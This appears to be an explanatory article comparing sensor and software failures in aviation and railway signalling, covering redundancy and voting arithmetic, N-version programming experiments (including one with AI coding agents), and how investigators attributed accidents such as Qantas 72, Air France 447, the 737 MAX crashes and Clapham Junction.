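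Many trains measure their speed by counting turns of a wheel. Suppose the program is set for a wheel diameter of 920 mm and the wheel has worn down to 840 mm. At a true speed of 80 km/h, the program calculates 88 km/h and brakes too early. If a technician corrects the setting to 840 mm and someone later fits new 920 mm wheels without changing it back, the program calculates 73 km/h at the same true speed and brakes too late.

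| Failure | In the air | On the railway | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | A vane freezes in one position | A relay stays closed when a train arrives | The reading no longer responds to changes |
| Drifting | A gyro's small error builds up during the flight | Wheel wear raises the calculated speed | Disagreement with other sensors grows slowly |
| Spiking | An air data unit sends brief false values | Poor contact makes a track circuit flicker | The reading changes faster than the real quantity could |
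| Blocked | Ice closes a pitot probe | Leaves insulate the wheels from the rails | The reading may look plausible |
| Lost | No signal arrives | A broken wire makes the section appear occupied | At once |

Even brief errors in sensor data can affect flight control. In 2008, two spikes in angle-of-attack data, 1.2 seconds apart, led an Airbus A330's computers to push the nose down, according to *Single Event Upset*, a page from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC.

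If only one of three sensors fails, taking the middle reading usually removes the error. For example, angle-of-attack readings of 4.1, 4.3 and 50 degrees give 4.3. But if two iced probes give speeds of 118 and 120 knots and the working one gives 270, the middle value is 120, and a program that discards the reading furthest from the other two will discard the only correct one.

### How the two kinds of failure usually differ

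| | Random hardware failure | Software failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Wear, heat, vibration or radiation | A mistake in the requirements, design or code |
| Timing | At a rate that fleet data reveal | Whenever conditions trigger the fault, perhaps years after release |
| Repeatability | The same conditions may not cause another failure | The same inputs and internal state cause the same failure |
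| Dependence between copies | Copies usually fail at different times | Identical copies with identical inputs fail together |
| Detectability | Comparing copies usually exposes it | Identical copies agree on the wrong answer |
| Repair | A new part restores the original failure rate | A correction removes the fault from every copy but may introduce another |

A spare computer can take over when a power supply breaks, but it may not help with a software fault if it runs the same software. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes such a failure at NATS, Britain's air traffic control company. A flight data server met a condition that its software could not handle and shut itself down, as its designers intended. The standby server took over, ran the same software and shut down too. The failure affected up to 1,900 flights.

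Even software with a long service record may fail in a new way. In 2020 an A330 lost all three of its primary flight control computers at touchdown, although the same software had completed more than 8.7 million flights without such a failure.

Restarting a computer can end a software failure without removing the fault. Ashmore and colleagues cite a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The condition was so brief that the aircraft coasted through it without the pilot noticing. Every later flight through that speed would carry the same risk until programmers corrected the code.

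### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each of three channels fails with probability p = 10^-4 in an hour, and the failures are independent. A majority vote fails if two or three channels fail:

3p²(1 - p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10^-8

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail together. That cause defeats the vote with probability 0.01 × 10^-4 = 10^-6, over 30 times the contribution from independent failures.

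Adding channels does not reduce the risk from a shared cause. With five channels, at least three must fail to defeat the vote. The probability of this happening through independent failures is only about 10^-11, but the shared cause still contributes 10^-6. To reduce that contribution to 10^-9, designers would have to ensure that no more than one failure in 100,000 affected every channel.

Redundant channels that run identical software on identical inputs share 100% of their software failures. If conditions that trigger a fault occur with probability 10^-4 in an hour, all three channels fail together with that probability, the same as for a single channel.

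Designers can reduce the overlap a little by connecting each copy of the program to its own sensors. Many faults appear only for a narrow range of inputs, so slightly different readings may trigger a fault in one copy and not the others. But Ashmore and colleagues point out that working sensors on the same aircraft measure nearly the same thing. Separate sensors help more when one fails and produces a wildly wrong value, because only one copy receives it.

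### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program examined simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. To qualify, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

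The programs did well individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of the inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of these. If the failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on only about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on software engineering from The Shape of Code.

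The shared faults appeared at both universities. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson, who did not blame the specification, suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

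Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalise from one problem. The programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. Their paper advised against relying on N-version programming where lives were at stake until there was more evidence, but did not conclude that it never works.

Les Hatton drew a more favourable conclusion from the same data in 1997. Daniels and Tudor quote his estimate that a majority vote of three versions was 5 to 9 times as reliable as a typical state-of-the-art version. He doubted that anyone could improve a single version that much, so he preferred several versions where failure had serious consequences.

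Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, find a larger average gain in these data, a factor of 19. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the factor would have been about 640. Voting helped, but assuming independence would have overstated the benefit more than thirtyfold.

Unlike Hatton, Littlewood and colleagues doubt that the gain from voting always grows as programs improve. When they removed the worst programs from the Knight and Leveson data, the gain fluctuated but tended to rise. They found the opposite trend in data from *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), which tested 20 versions of a program under six sets of conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting improved reliability 64-fold under the conditions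 where the average version failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only about twofold where it failed on 0.004%. If this trend is general, voting helps least with the very reliable programs that aircraft need. However, neither experiment was designed to measure the trend, and Littlewood and colleagues think it very difficult to predict which trend a particular project will follow.

The second experiment also shows that sensor failures can expose faults in software. The average version failed about 760 times as often under the worst conditions as under the best.

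In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with programs written by AI. Of 69 attempts, with various AI models and three programming languages, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, as the specification required. Programs written in different languages also failed together, and in 81 such pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

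Ron and colleagues still recommend the method, because voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. But one of the programs caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single-program average is about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program.

### Should regulators demand different software?

EASA and the FAA, the European and US aviation regulators, have disagreed about whether careful development is enough when one software fault could disable every channel. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA would not accept careful development as the only protection against a total loss of flight controls. EASA wanted independence between channels but said that it did not insist on different software. Daniels and Tudor disagree with EASA. They trace its position to a draft that it never formally issued and a withdrawn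 paper, and say that the research cited in that paper does not support the position.

Experts from both agencies and their Canadian and Brazilian counterparts met between 2022 and 2025 to settle the matter. Their report, the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, says that manufacturers need both error minimisation (working carefully to keep mistakes out of the design) and error tolerance (designing the system so that a mistake that gets through does not cause a catastrophe). This is closer to the position Daniels and Tudor attribute to EASA.

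Using different software is only one way to tolerate errors. A different compiler for each channel protects against a compiler error, but if both channels follow the same wrong requirement, both will fail. The Certification Management Team therefore recommends protection at a higher level where possible, such as a simpler backup function or a monitor that checks the behaviour of the whole system. It accepts that complete tolerance may be impossible for something as complex as fly-by-wire, and that authorities may still judge the same design differently.

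By this reasoning, formally proved code still needs error tolerance, because proof is a way to prevent mistakes rather than handle those that remain. The report allows a possible exception for components simple enough to test and analyse completely.

Keeping programs different is also difficult. On a project before the 777, Boeing found that separate software teams asked so many questions about the requirements that the teams were no longer independent. The 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each with three lanes that use different processors and compilers. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between the lanes lies in the hardware and compilers.

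Using two different programs is easier on a railway because there is a safe response when they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish system in the Gothenburg area that turned the signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. However, comparing the results would not detect the error if both programs wrongly cleared the same signal.

### Failures that do not fit the categories

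**Radiation.** A single event upset occurs when one energetic particle, often a product of cosmic rays, flips a bit in a computer. The particle strikes at random, but the software affects what the flipped bit does. SIDC reports around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. At that rate, one particular 4-byte value would change about 2.4 × 10^-7 times per hour. If an error in that value could cause a catastrophe, this would be over 200 times the permitted rate.

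Suppose the program keeps three copies of the value, compares them every second and restores any copy that differs. It loses the value only if particles change two copies within the same second. If the strikes are independent and the comparison itself works, the probability of this is about 5 × 10^-17 per hour. Under the same radiation, this program is about five billion times less likely to lose the value than one that keeps a single copy.

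Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery*, says that his team stored three copies of critical data in the A380's landing gear software, one of them with every bit inverted. Airliners typically also have error-correcting memory, which uses extra bits to repair a flipped one, but it does not protect the processor's registers and cache. Checksums can detect changes to stored data, and a watchdog timer can restart a computer that stops responding. The main defence is to run several channels and vote on their outputs, since one particle will affect only one channel. The Vital Coded Processor on the Paris metro instead checks the calculations within a single channel.

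Software changes can weaken these defences. After an A320 suddenly pitched down in October 2025, Airbus found that a recent software release was vulnerable to upsets and had airlines go back to the previous version.

Ice can disable several identical probes at once because they fly through the same cloud, so their failures are not independent. Suppose severe icing occurs in one flight hour in 1,000, and each probe then has a 10% chance of failing. If probes never fail otherwise, each probe's average failure probability is 10^-4 per hour, the same as in the voting example. During icing, at least two of three probes fail with probability 0.028. Over all hours, the vote therefore fails with probability 2.8 × 10^-5 per hour, more than 900 times the figure for independent failures.

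The same calculation helps explain the Knight and Leveson result, with difficult inputs in place of the icy hours. Most programs handle ordinary inputs correctly, but each is much more likely to fail on a difficult one, so several often fail together even though their programmers never spoke to each other.

Vibration and heat can also affect several channels at once, as with the overheated A320 computers. Using different hardware or placing the channels in different locations may then help more than adding another identical channel.

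Engineers design many complex chips by writing in a hardware description language, which Daniels and Tudor compare to programming. A mistake in that text goes into every chip made from it. The Certification Management Team therefore groups electronic parts by complexity, and assesses processors and complex programmable chips for design errors but not resistors or simple logic circuits. A complex programmable chip can fail from wear as well as from design errors.

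Software failures can seem random. One program in the Knight and Leveson experiment sometimes returned a value it had never set, so the result was whatever happened to be in that part of the computer's memory. This fault caused 607 failures in the million tests. Rerunning a test with the same radar data would not necessarily reproduce the failure unless the tester also restored the memory to the same state.

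### Which differences are real

Sensors can fail randomly or because of design faults, but software has only design faults. Replacing a worn sensor with an identical one fixes the problem, but if the sensor was badly designed, the replacement will have the same fault, as will a reinstalled copy of a faulty program. Software failures are therefore repeatable under the same conditions, including everything in memory and the exact timing.

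Sensor and software failures only tend to differ in timing, dependence and detectability. Both can occur at a steady average rate in a steady environment. Sensors often fail one at a time, which makes them easy to outvote, but ice can cause similar wrong readings in several probes. Separately written programs often give different outputs when one is wrong, but not reliably enough to assume they fail independently.

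Fleet data may show that one probe fails every 10,000 hours, but multiplying such figures gives the failure rate of a whole set of probes only if failures from a shared cause are rare enough to ignore. Showing by testing alone that shared causes disable the whole set less than once in a billion hours would take impractically long, just as it does for software.

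## How aircraft failures are attributed

An aircraft accident seldom has a single cause. Typically, a sensor gives wrong readings, software responds in a way nobody intended, and the outcome then depends on the pilots. The number of accidents counted as software failures therefore depends on how investigators separate these causes and on what later writers mean by "software failure".

### What an investigation report decides

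Investigators try to prevent the next accident and leave liability to the courts. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) states that apportioning blame is not one of the bureau's functions. France's BEA gives improving aviation safety as its sole objective in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Poland's State Commission on Aircraft Accidents Investigation goes further in its *Final Report, accident 2020/1515, SOCATA MS 893 E-D, D-EGET* (2021), on a light aircraft, which cites EU law and warns readers not to treat its wording as a sign of anyone's guilt.

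Reports by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) list contributing safety factors. An event or condition qualifies if, without it, the accident would probably have been avoided or less harmful, or another contributing factor would probably have been absent. One accident can have many such factors. For example, if ice blocks a probe and software mishandles the reading, both qualify because removing either would probably have prevented the accident. Conditions that raised the risk but do not meet this test are listed separately as "other safety factors". The ATSB can recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

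In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also states a probable cause, often in a single sentence. In 1996, a Northwest Airlines A320 pitched unexpectedly while climbing out of Boston. According to NTSB Reports (1996), an independent archive of the board's records, the probable cause was an undetermined intermittent fault in the system that moves the horizontal stabiliser. The board identified the faulty system but not what was wrong with it. US law bars the board's probable-cause findings from lawsuits for damages.

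Investigators do not usually sort software faults into implementation errors and requirement errors, so the answers in this table are partly interpretation.

| Case | Did a sensor or data unit fail? | Did code depart from its specification? | Was the specification unsafe? | Did the crew recover? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa A320, Warsaw, 1993 | No | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Malaysia Airlines 777, near Perth, 2005 | Yes | Probably | Perhaps incomplete | Yes | 0 |
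| Qantas A330, 2008 | Yes | No | Yes, incomplete | Yes | 0 |
| Air France A330, 2009 | Yes | No sign of it | Debatable | No | 228 |
| Lion Air 737 MAX, 2018 | Yes | Yes, in a warning | Yes | No | 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, 2019 | Yes | Not in the function that pushed the nose down | Yes | No | 157 |
| JetBlue A320, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The autopilot did | 0 |

### Warsaw: working sensors and an unsafe rule

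On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain as a storm front crossed the airport. This account follows the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

Ground spoilers and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, are dangerous if they operate in flight. The A320's software therefore released them only when there was evidence of a landing. It released the spoilers only if either each main landing gear leg carried at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress its shock absorber, or the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. It released the reversers only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The pilots could not override these rules.

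Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind, so the pilots added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked to counter a crosswind, but they actually had a tailwind well above the A320's limit of 10 knots. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers started to work only after the left gear touched down. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more, and water on the runway reduced their grip. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died.

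A rough calculation suggests that the nine seconds mattered. The commission estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway, or about 1,585 metres in total from the point where the left leg touched. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and the aircraft was moving at 170 knots at the first touchdown, compared with 154 when the left leg touched. With the same braking from the first touchdown, it would have needed about 1,930 metres and stopped about 100 metres before the end of the runway. The actual margin would have been smaller, because the wings were still carrying much of the weight and the tyres would have gripped less well.

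The commission named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause. It found that the crew could and should have abandoned the landing and tried again. It added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the brakes, and asked Airbus to consider an emergency override.

The sensors gave correct readings, since the left shock absorber was uncompressed, and the software applied its rule correctly. But the rule did not allow for a fast landing on one leg. A proof that the code matched its specification would still have succeeded.

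### Malaysia Airlines: a failed sensor returns to use

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when its displays warned that it was close to both its maximum speed and a stall. The nose rose, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The automatic throttle then increased thrust in response to the false low speed, and the nose rose again. The crew flew back to Perth by hand and landed safely.

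The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the problem to the unit that supplies the flight computers with air data and motion data. It contained six accelerometers, more than it needed, and its software excluded any that failed. The sequence was as follows:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began giving falsely high values. The software excluded it.
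2. The unit stored a record of the failure, but the software did not check that record when it restarted.
3. On the day of the upset, accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it and began using accelerometer 5 again.

Of the flight control cases here, this is the closest to an implementation error. The design was meant to ensure that the unit used data only from working sensors, but it failed to do so. However, the ATSB does not settle whether any written requirement covered a restart after a failure. Certification tests checked the software against the original specification, and none combined a high-reading accelerometer, a restart and a second failure.

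The unit's fault tolerance also allowed the airline to keep flying with a broken sensor for four years. The 777's maintenance computer had recorded an internal failure, but Boeing did not require the unit to be replaced until redundancy fell further. Boeing told the ATSB that operators who replaced a unit earlier did so for economic reasons, not safety. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper in NASA's archive about this upset, is named for the way such systems can hide a failure.

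Four weeks after the upset, the FAA ordered airlines to reinstall version 03 of the software. That version contained the same error, but its other functions had suppressed the error's effects until changes in version 04 exposed them again. The manufacturer later removed the error in version 08.

### Qantas 72: spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values, or spikes, labelled as valid. Two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond. A milder pitch-down followed less than three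 minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The ATSB explains that the computers compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If the reading from unit 1 or 2 differed greatly from the other two, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead of the new data. This worked for a single spike, but if another arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could treat it as real and lower the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening.

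The unit's processor had probably sent values with the wrong labels, for example an altitude labelled as an angle. The ATSB never found the trigger. It judged a software bug, vibration and radio interference unlikely, and had too little evidence to decide whether a cosmic particle was responsible. The same failure had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation.

Airbus had introduced the weakness in 1991 or 1992, when it redesigned the algorithm to correct a problem found in flight tests. The ATSB accepts that this looks like a case of incomplete requirements but does not find that description very useful, because engineers would have written a requirement about repeated spikes only if they had already thought of them. A general requirement to tolerate any failure of one unit might not have led to extra tests. The ATSB therefore places the problem mainly in the safety assessment,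 which should have included a search for dangerous combinations of inputs.

It suggests that engineers could probably have found the weakness by systematically examining how the algorithm handled every type of input, especially as it switched between modes. A model checker can do this if its model lets a faulty unit send any value at any time. If engineers model only the failures they already know about, the proof will miss the same case. The ATSB had similar doubts about automated safety analysis, which at the time dealt mostly with simple, known failures.

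The ATSB also compared the upset with the certification targets. It classed the effect as hazardous, not catastrophic, because a worse outcome was very unlikely. One event in 28 million flight hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10^-8 per hour, below the target limit of 10^-7. But with only one event, the upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence is about 1.7 × 10^-7 per hour, so the record alone does not show that the design met its target.

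### Air France 447 and the 737 MAX

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes. All 216 passengers and 12 crew died (AeroSafety World, 2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, so the measured airspeeds disagreed. The autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law, which has fewer protections. The French investigators then cite "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

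Nothing in that sequence suggests that the code departed from its specification. When the computers could not determine which speed was right, they handed control to the pilots, as the designers intended. The safety of that requirement is debatable, because it gave the pilots an aircraft with fewer protections just as their instruments became unreliable. The aircraft had not stalled when the autopilot disconnected, so recovery was possible, but the pilots did not recover when a stall warning later sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

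According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France had recognised shortcomings in the sensor probes, and modifications began two days before the crash. EASA had reviewed earlier icing events and decided not to make new probes mandatory. The failure therefore reflects human decisions as well as icing.

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) acted on a false angle-of-attack reading. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose when the angle of attack appeared too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to lower the nose repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight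 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

MCAS did what its specification required, but the specification was unsafe because it let one sensor repeatedly trigger a powerful stabiliser movement and relied on pilots to recognise the problem quickly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. A different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, switched off the electric stabiliser controls and landed safely, but Boeing was wrong to count on crews doing this.

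Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, published in 2019, lists nine contributing factors. They include the reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the faulty calibration and the crew's handling of the emergency. They also include a departure from requirements. Boeing had intended every MAX to warn its pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the display software did so only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Without the warning, the crew and the mechanics had one less clue to the fault, though its absence did not cause the stabiliser to move.

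National investigators can disagree even about why a sensor failed. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the false readings on flight 302 to an electrical fault. The NTSB argued that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane.

### The JetBlue upset of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. The plane was carrying 124 people, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025).

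Early evidence pointed to one of the two computers that control the elevators and ailerons (ELACs). JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as the cause and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other, according to the BEA notice *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*.

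Four weeks later, Airbus and the regulators required airlines to change the affected computers or their software before further flights. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Many needed no work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register and estimated that only about 550 might need a modification, which would take three hours per aircraft. The FAA considered the possible consequences far worse than the JetBlue injuries, because an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure.

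The public explanations differ in emphasis:

| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Airbus's press statement | Intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls need |
| NTSB's preliminary account | Airbus identified a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor |
| FAA directive | A malfunction of the ELAC was a possible contributing factor |
| Thales, which makes the ELAC | The function concerned depends on software outside its responsibility |

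These explanations can all be true. Suppose a particle flipped a bit and the new software, unlike the old, let the wrong value reach the elevators. Under the ATSB's test, both the particle and the software would be contributing factors, because the incident would probably not have happened if either had been absent. Designers have to protect against radiation-induced bit flips, which are a known hazard, so a radiation strike would not excuse the software's failure to block the wrong value.

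The evidence for "intense" solar radiation is weak. Visual Approach (2025), an aviation consultancy's newsletter, reports that US satellite data showed unusually low solar radiation on the day of the flight and in the week before. A severe solar storm did occur from 11 to 13 November, while many aircraft still had the affected software, but the newsletter reports no known similar upset during it. The newsletter gets other details wrong, including the number of injuries and whether the pilots took manual control, but anyone can check the satellite data.

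Cosmic rays from outside the solar system reach cruising aircraft all the time, so a particle strike can happen even when the sun is quiet. The lack of upsets during the November storm is only weak evidence against radiation if the failure also required a rare coincidence, such as a switch between computers at the wrong moment.

The case against the new software is stronger. The problem appeared soon after Airbus introduced version L104, and the remedy was to return to the earlier version, L103+. Daniels suspects, though he calls it a guess, that L104 added a function whose results the other channel did not check and whose critical data had too little protection. In the mailing-list exchange *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Daniels, 2025), Ladkin found it astonishing that engineers had got the protection right and then got it wrong in a later version.

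Only one upset is known, so a period without another would prove little, and confidence in the remedy has to come mainly from Airbus's analysis of the software. The remedy also does not show that L103+ is free of the fault, as the 777's version 03 illustrates.

Even if L104 was responsible, the type of error would still be unknown. It was an implementation error if L104's specification required protected copies of the data and a programmer left them out, or a requirement error if nobody specified the protection.

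The NTSB has also sent other components to their manufacturers for testing. The advisers it added later include LITEF, a German maker of inertial sensors, so the investigation may extend beyond the ELAC. Daniels wrote in May 2026 that the investigation was still open and that Airbus had released nothing further.

Some passengers have sued Airbus and Thales in Tampa without waiting for the result of the investigation. *JetBlue Passengers Sue Airbus Over Terrifying Mid-Air Software Glitch* (Ishara, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of negligence in testing the ELAC, call its software defective and unreasonably dangerous, and seek more than $75,000 in damages. The court may have to decide which company was responsible for the software. The NTSB can leave that question open if the answer would not help to prevent another upset.

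### Has software failure ever destroyed an airliner?

Engineers often cite the safety record of airliners as evidence that aviation software standards work. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) wrote that no hull loss in passenger service had been attributed to software failure, though more than 22,000 certified jets were flying. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair. Daniels called this record "comforting and surprising".

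He repeated the claim on a mailing list on 26 October 2018, this time writing "software fault" and citing more than 25,000 jets. Three days later, the Lion Air aircraft crashed. By 2022 Daniels and Tudor had narrowed the claim to software that failed to implement its requirements. Daniels had already drawn this distinction in 2014, so the change was not simply a retreat. He had cited Warsaw as an example of software that correctly implemented unsafe requirements, and noted that most incidents in a list compiled by Ladkin were of that kind.

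The count for the cases described here depends on the definition:

| What counts as a loss due to software | Aircraft | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Code that departed from its requirements was the main cause | None | 0 |
| Code that departed from its requirements was a contributing factor | Lion Air | 189 |
| Code departed from its requirements, or followed unsafe ones | Warsaw, Lion Air, Ethiopian Airlines | 348 |
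| As above, or automation handed the pilots a situation they could not manage | The same three and Air France | 576 |

The third definition is the most useful for judging whether passengers are safe from software, because a passenger gains nothing from MCAS having matched its specification. The narrower definitions are useful for judging DO-178B, whose purpose is to ensure that software correctly implements its requirements. Even for that purpose, the missing warning on the Lion Air aircraft is an awkward case. The fourth definition is probably too broad, since it could attribute to software almost any accident in which the autopilot disconnects.

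The count also depends on the word "ascribed". Warsaw does not contradict the 2014 claim, because the Polish commission named the crew's actions as the cause. The 777, Qantas and JetBlue upsets do not count under any of these definitions, because the aircraft survived.

Even after the 737 MAX crashes, Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. They use this record to argue that regulators could hold AI to numerical limits on failure, citing the 10^-9 target for flight control. But the FAA does not require a measured failure rate for software, so the record does not show that anyone has verified one.

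### What earned the record

Few airliners have crashed because of incorrectly implemented software, but this does not show which safety practice prevented such crashes. Airliners with critical software have generally had a demanding standard, redundant computers, trained pilots and close investigation of accidents together, and no comparable fleet has flown with one of these protections missing.

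Thomas, a software engineer on the same mailing list, made a similar point within hours of Daniels's message. In *A small taste of what we're up against* (2018), he argued that aviation is a special case because a crash can threaten a manufacturer's survival, investigators examine every hull loss closely, and companies invest heavily in aircraft that can survive the failure of a component. He thought these advantages made it hard to apply aviation's success to other industries.

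Pilots have also prevented some losses. The Malaysia Airlines crew had no checklist for their situation but flew the aircraft home by hand. Daniels worried that the industry had relied on automation less than it supposed, and that crews were becoming less able to cope when automation failed. If so, the accident record could worsen even if the software stayed the same.

Airlines can also avoid software they distrust. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that US airlines have for years refused to install the latest flight management software on their 737 MAX aircraft, preferring a version almost a decade old. This software guides the aircraft along its route and is separate from MCAS. According to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*, one fault in the newer software could disengage the automatic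 guidance during an aborted landing. The Canadian airline WestJet first encountered it in service in November 2024. In October 2026 the FAA decided it was not a safety risk, because pilots keep full control and receive clear indications. The newer versions have caused no known crash, but this may be partly because many airlines did not use them.

Daniels proposed an experiment to separate the effects of the standard. One team would take an existing open-source program and verify it to level D, and another would verify the same program to level C, then B, then A. Comparing the defects found with the effort spent would show what each level added. The experiment could show which checks find mistakes in code, but not how much pilots or redundant computers contribute to safety. Daniels was concerned that a company might save money by dropping a practice that turned out to matter.

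The Boeing 777's flight computers contained a function that compared data from the main unit with data from a backup and selected a middle value. Analysis and tests during development indicated that the errors it guarded against could not occur, but Boeing kept it. In 2005, the function limited the effect of a failed accelerometer and made the resulting upset less severe.

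## How railway signalling failures are attributed

Railway engineers classify a signalling failure as right-side (safe) or wrong-side (unsafe) by its effect, before anyone knows its cause. In *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989), Anthony Hidden, the barrister who led the public inquiry, calls the worst wrong-side failures "utter anathema" to a signalling engineer.

The distinction helps a railway decide which failures to investigate. Collisions are rare, so engineers learn more about the risk from wrong-side failures that harmed nobody. But the category is so broad that a raw count of these failures is a poor measure of danger. Between June 1985 and December 1988, British Rail collected 106 reports of wrong-side failures in the area it was resignalling around Waterloo station in London. According to the analysis that Hidden reprints, only three were relevant to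 the Clapham crash. Another 67 concerned imperfect signals, such as those with failed lamps, and 20 were misclassified or involved equipment that was working correctly.

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), like its counterparts in aviation, does not assign blame. It calls a cause "probable" if it is highly likely and "possible" if some evidence supports it but significant doubt remains. It lists management problems separately as underlying factors. By contrast, the Hidden inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction crash devoted a chapter to who was responsible.

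### Clapham Junction: a wire left in place

On 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction in London, then hit an empty train coming the other way. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured.

The signal behind the stationary train should have been red. Two relays (electrically operated switches) controlled it, one for each of two sections of track ahead. On 27 November, a technician rewired the relay room to bring this new signal into use. He should have removed an old wire, but he left one end attached to a fuse and the other loose beside its old terminal. According to Hansard (1989), the record of debates in the British parliament, further work on 11 December accidentally moved the wire and made a connection, which allowed current to bypass one of the relays.

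| Wiring | The signal can show something other than red when |
|---|---|
| As designed | Both sections are clear |
| With the loose wire | The second section is clear |

A train standing in the first section no longer affected the signal. Hidden traced the wiring error to working practices, inadequate testing and poor management. The circuit contained no software, and he found nothing wrong with its relays, whose design dated from the early twentieth century.

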